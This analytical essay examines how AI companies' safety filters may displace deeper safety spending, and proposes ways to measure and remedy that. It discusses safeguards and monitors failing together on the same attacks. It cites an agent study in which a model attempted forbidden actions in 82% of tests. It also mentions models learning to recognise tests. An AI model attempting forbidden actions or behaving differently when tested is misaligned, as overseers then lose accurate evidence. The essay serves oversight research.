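Companies often describe their safety research without saying how much they spend on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from Amazon's safety framework about the company's research awards, university centers and AI lab. The passage contains no amounts, so it would still be accurate if Amazon halved the spending.

The amount spent on deeper safety work can also mislead. Suppose a developer adds a filter, and over the next two years its spending on deeper work rises from $40 million to $60 million while its total research spending rises from $1 billion to $2 billion. The company can truthfully announce a 50% increase in spending on deeper work, even though that work's share of research spending has fallen from 4% to 3%.

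The filter's effect depends on what the company would have spent on deeper work without the filter, which neither figure shows. Suppose a similar developer with no filter also started at $40 million. If that developer's spending reached $80 million, the filter may have displaced $20 million of deeper work, even though the company's spending rose to $60 million. If the developer's spending reached only $50 million, the filter may have brought in an extra $10 million, even though the share fell.

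The figures also don't show whether deeper work kept up with the danger. A 50% increase in deeper work was more than enough if the danger grew by 25%, but too little if the danger doubled.

| | Danger grows by 25% | Danger doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Similar developer reaches $50 million | Filter added $10 million, and deeper work keeps up | Filter added $10 million, but deeper work falls behind |
| Similar developer reaches $80 million | Filter displaced $20 million, but deeper work keeps up | Filter displaced $20 million, and deeper work falls behind |

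Deeper work can fall behind for reasons other than the filter. If the similar developer without a filter reached only $50 million, scrapping the filter would probably leave deeper work even further behind.

Which figure matters more depends on how safety work reduces risk. In the model from *Notes on risk compensation*, the probability of survival depends on the amount of safety work relative to capability. With a starting probability of 78% and a 50% increase in safety work, survival rises to 81% if capability grows by 25% and falls to 72% if capability doubles. Gan instead assumes that safety knowledge depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety research. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the rest grows with the square root of the share. If the share fell from 4% to 3%, learning would slow by about 6%, however many dollars the company spent.

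Growth in danger is harder to measure than spending. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm the model does. Similarly, a model that scores twice as high on a hacking test may be much more than twice as dangerous, or hardly more dangerous.

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of how it divides its computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development from July 13 to 20. One week of data can't show a trend, but repeating the measurement before and after Anthropic's next big safeguard could show whether that share changes.

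*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish such figures regularly, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check them. In its example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 4% for other research and 4% for classifiers that look for misuse. Because the classifiers are listed separately, an outsider could see whether their share grew while the share for other research shrank.

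But Dean and Larsen count any research that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety, so much alignment work would be counted in the 64%. They also expect an error of about 6%, even with thorough auditing, if companies try hard to mislead the auditors. If that means 6% of all computing power, the error is larger than the whole category where an outsider would look for displacement.

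### Whether the safeguards fail together

A company can test for shared failures by trying the same attacks on each safeguard separately and recording which ones get through. Suppose a filter and a monitor each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks. If they fail independently, about 10 attacks will get past both. If 60 do, the monitor stops only 40 of the 100 attacks the filter missed, instead of about 90.

An outsider should therefore ask how many attacks got past both the filter and the monitor. That number may still understate the risk if the testers used only well-known attacks, which the builders of both safeguards had probably seen. It also helps to ask what the safeguards share, such as an underlying model, training data or a maintenance team.

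### Whether the company states the remaining risk

A useful statement of risk gives the chance of a specified harm over a specified period, with the safeguards in place. Anthropic's August report gives an overall level of risk for each type of threat, but it covers events only up to July 15, which Mowshowitz thinks is a long delay at the current pace of AI. For example, it could not cover Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1.

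Whether risk is measured per conversation or in total also matters. If a filter halves the risk per conversation and the number of conversations triples, the total risk rises by 50%. A company could accurately report the drop per conversation and omit the rise in total risk. Outsiders should ask for both figures and the assumptions behind them, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose optimistic assumptions.

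### What happens when the safeguard fails

Testers can find out how much a safeguard is holding back by counting a model's attempted violations as well as its successful ones. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which outside checks could block an AI agent's forbidden actions. In one set of conditions, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation 82% of the time but succeeded only 41% of the time. Someone who saw only the second figure would not know that the rate could double if the checks failed.

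Comparing the two figures over time could also reveal displacement. Suppose one version of an agent attempts something forbidden in 40% of tests and a filter blocks half of those attempts. The next version attempts it in 80% of tests, but a better filter blocks three-quarters. In both cases, 20% of the tests end in harm. The company could report that safety hadn't changed, although the agent had become twice as likely to misbehave.

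An increase in attempts to break rules doesn't prove that the company neglected deeper safety work. The new version of the model might have more tools and so more chances to break a rule, or the tests might be harder. A decrease can also be misleading if the model has learned to recognize tests.

Staff behavior also matters. An outsider could ask for the results of a drill in which the company secretly disables the filter on a test system and measures how long staff take to notice, and then to stop the system. If nobody notices for a week, the company is relying on the filter more heavily than its list of safeguards suggests.

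### Studies that could measure the effect

When Trammell published *Notes on risk compensation*, he knew of no estimates of how large the effect is in AI, and he asked readers to tell him of any. Researchers could try to estimate it by comparing companies, running experiments or studying release decisions.

#### Comparing companies over time

Suppose one developer adds a filter in January 2027 and a similar developer adds one a year later. If spending on deeper work grows by $10 million at the first developer during 2027 and by $25 million at the second, the filter may have displaced $15 million. If it did, the second developer's spending should also grow more slowly in 2028, which provides a second test.

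The main obstacle is that there are few developers to compare. If one of six developers adopts a filter, it has a one-in-six chance of showing the largest fall in deeper safety work by luck. If three of the six adopt one, there are 20 possible groups of three, so the chance that the adopters show the three largest falls by luck is 1 in 20. Even this perfect result would only just meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

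Delayed responses also make displacement harder to detect. Trammell warns that safety work may seem to have had no effect on releases simply because developers haven't responded yet. If a company takes 18 months to wind down a research team after adding a filter, a study of the first year would find no effect. By the time the effect appeared, the late adopter would have a filter too, and the study would have no comparison group.

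Deployers would be easier to study than developers because there are thousands of them. A regulator that required banks to filter their chatbots' replies could give a randomly chosen half of them an extra six months to comply. Researchers could then check whether the banks with filters did less to limit what their chatbots could access. The delay would leave some customers without the filter for six months, and the result might not apply to developers.

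#### Budget experiments

Researchers could also ask AI company staff to divide a $100 million budget between capability research and deeper safety work, and give some of them the further option of funding a filter. Comparing only these two groups would be misleading, because money spent on the filter leaves less for the other options. A third group could therefore be told that the company already has the filter and that it costs nothing.

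Suppose people with no filter give deeper work $30 million on average, people who get a filter free give it $26 million, and people who can buy the filter for $10 million give it $22 million. The free filter uses none of the budget, so the first $4 million drop is due to people believing that deeper work matters less now. The further $4 million drop among people who can buy the filter is due to having to pay for it.

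Such an experiment would show cause and effect clearly, but it would use imaginary money, while real budgets result from arguments between departments. Employees who guessed the study's purpose might also give answers that made their employer look careful.

An experiment on real work could avoid some of these problems. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) argues that when managers see AI produce a preliminary safety analysis in minutes, engineers face more pressure to finish the whole analysis quickly. The engineers also have to choose between checking the hazards the AI found and looking for ones it missed. Researchers could give half of a group of engineers an AI draft that omits several known hazards, then measure how long each engineer in the group works and how many of the omitted hazards each one finds.

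#### Records of release decisions

The most direct evidence would come from companies' release decisions. Before testing a safeguard, a company could record what it would do with the model if the safeguard passed and if it failed, and leave a copy with an outside body. After a few dozen decisions, researchers could see how often a successful test had led a company to release a model it would otherwise have delayed.

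The main obstacle to telling layered defense from displacement is secrecy, which can limit what even a trusted outsider publishes. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access to Anthropic and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

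Release records might need fewer redactions, since the number of models that a company delayed reveals little about how it built them. But staff who expected outsiders to read the records might write them to look good, for example by recording a plan to delay a release out of caution when they never intended to delay it.

### Possible remedies

#### Stating what a safeguard doesn't cover

Disclosing a safeguard's limits has the best experimental evidence of the remedies considered here, because support for a hypothetical carbon tax recovered when researchers told people how little the green-energy default would achieve. Guest and colleagues recommend that researchers say which hazards a safety technique addresses and whether they expect it to work on more capable systems. A filter's developers might state in its documentation that they tested it only in English and only on models up to a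 certain level of capability.

Stating a safeguard's limits takes little effort, but a detailed list of gaps could help attackers, so a company might give the full version only to its board, auditors and customers. The statement also wouldn't keep a well-informed company out of the dangerous valley.

#### Protecting the budget for deeper work

A company could reserve money or computing power for safety work and bar managers from moving it to other projects. OpenAI's promise of 20% of the computing power it had secured shows that an announcement isn't enough. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a legal minimum, starting at about 5% of a company's computing power and later rising to perhaps 25%. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code, so a company that relabeled capability research as safety research would give its discoveries to its rivals.

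A low minimum for the share of computing power that goes to safety work might change little. In July, 6% of Anthropic's research and development computing power went to safety work, which would be about 4% of the company's total if research and development uses 70% of it. A company already above the minimum could also cut its share to that level. The publication rule could make safety work less useful, because researchers might avoid experiments on the company's best systems to keep the details secret.

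The evidence that a higher minimum would reduce risk comes from models. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25%, the labs raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, taking the increase from what they use to serve customers. Risk still falls, but by less than if they had kept to their old pace. Making safety research more productive also reduces risk, but the labs again race faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit.

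In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a single regulated lab that diverts computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, without slowing its capability research. In an illustrative scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service over 18 months. If the scenario were right, the reduction in risk would far outweigh the lost service, but the lab would lose revenue, and the model leaves out rivals that could take advantage of the reduced service.

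IFP, a think tank, proposes moving resources to either safety research or wider use of existing AI, but only when automated AI research crosses a specified risk threshold. This would cost less until then, but it depends on measuring the danger in time.

#### Setting expiry dates

The case for expiry dates is based on evidence that safeguards weaken, as with the monitoring of written reasoning, and not on any trial of the dates themselves. The company's permission to rely on a safeguard should expire, not the safeguard itself, because users would lose their protection if it switched off. For example, approval to offer a model with a particular filter could lapse after six months, or as soon as the company changed the model, unless new tests showed that the filter still worked.

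Testing could take a lot of staff time. A company with ten safeguards that each require three weeks of testing twice a year would need 60 weeks of testing annually, more than one team could manage. If the testers came from the alignment group, the testing would displace the alignment work it was meant to protect. Renewal could also become a formality, especially if millions of customers depended on the model.

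#### Requiring outside approval

A regulator that can refuse a release addresses risk compensation most directly, because the company can no longer decide alone that a filter justifies taking more risk. The US government has shown it can make a company withdraw a model, but that doesn't show its decisions reduce harm. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) describes a White House framework that would give officials up to 30 days to review some models before wider release. A review costs the company sales and delays any public benefits, including better tools for people who defend computer systems.

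AI Futures Project proposes giving several outside assessors the same access as employees, averaging their estimates of each company's risk and having the government set a limit. The group considers this the best option if done well, but warns that companies would press assessors for lower estimates, that a government could use the system against companies it disliked, and that a poor version could crowd out rules that are harder to game. Mandatory insurance is another possibility. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that insurers would insist on minimum safety measures, which would leave the government with less to judge.

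Regulatory approval does more to prevent displacement if it also depends on deeper safety work and, where the developer and deployer both contribute to the risk, on safety work by both. A regulator would need the companies' budget and staffing records to enforce these conditions.
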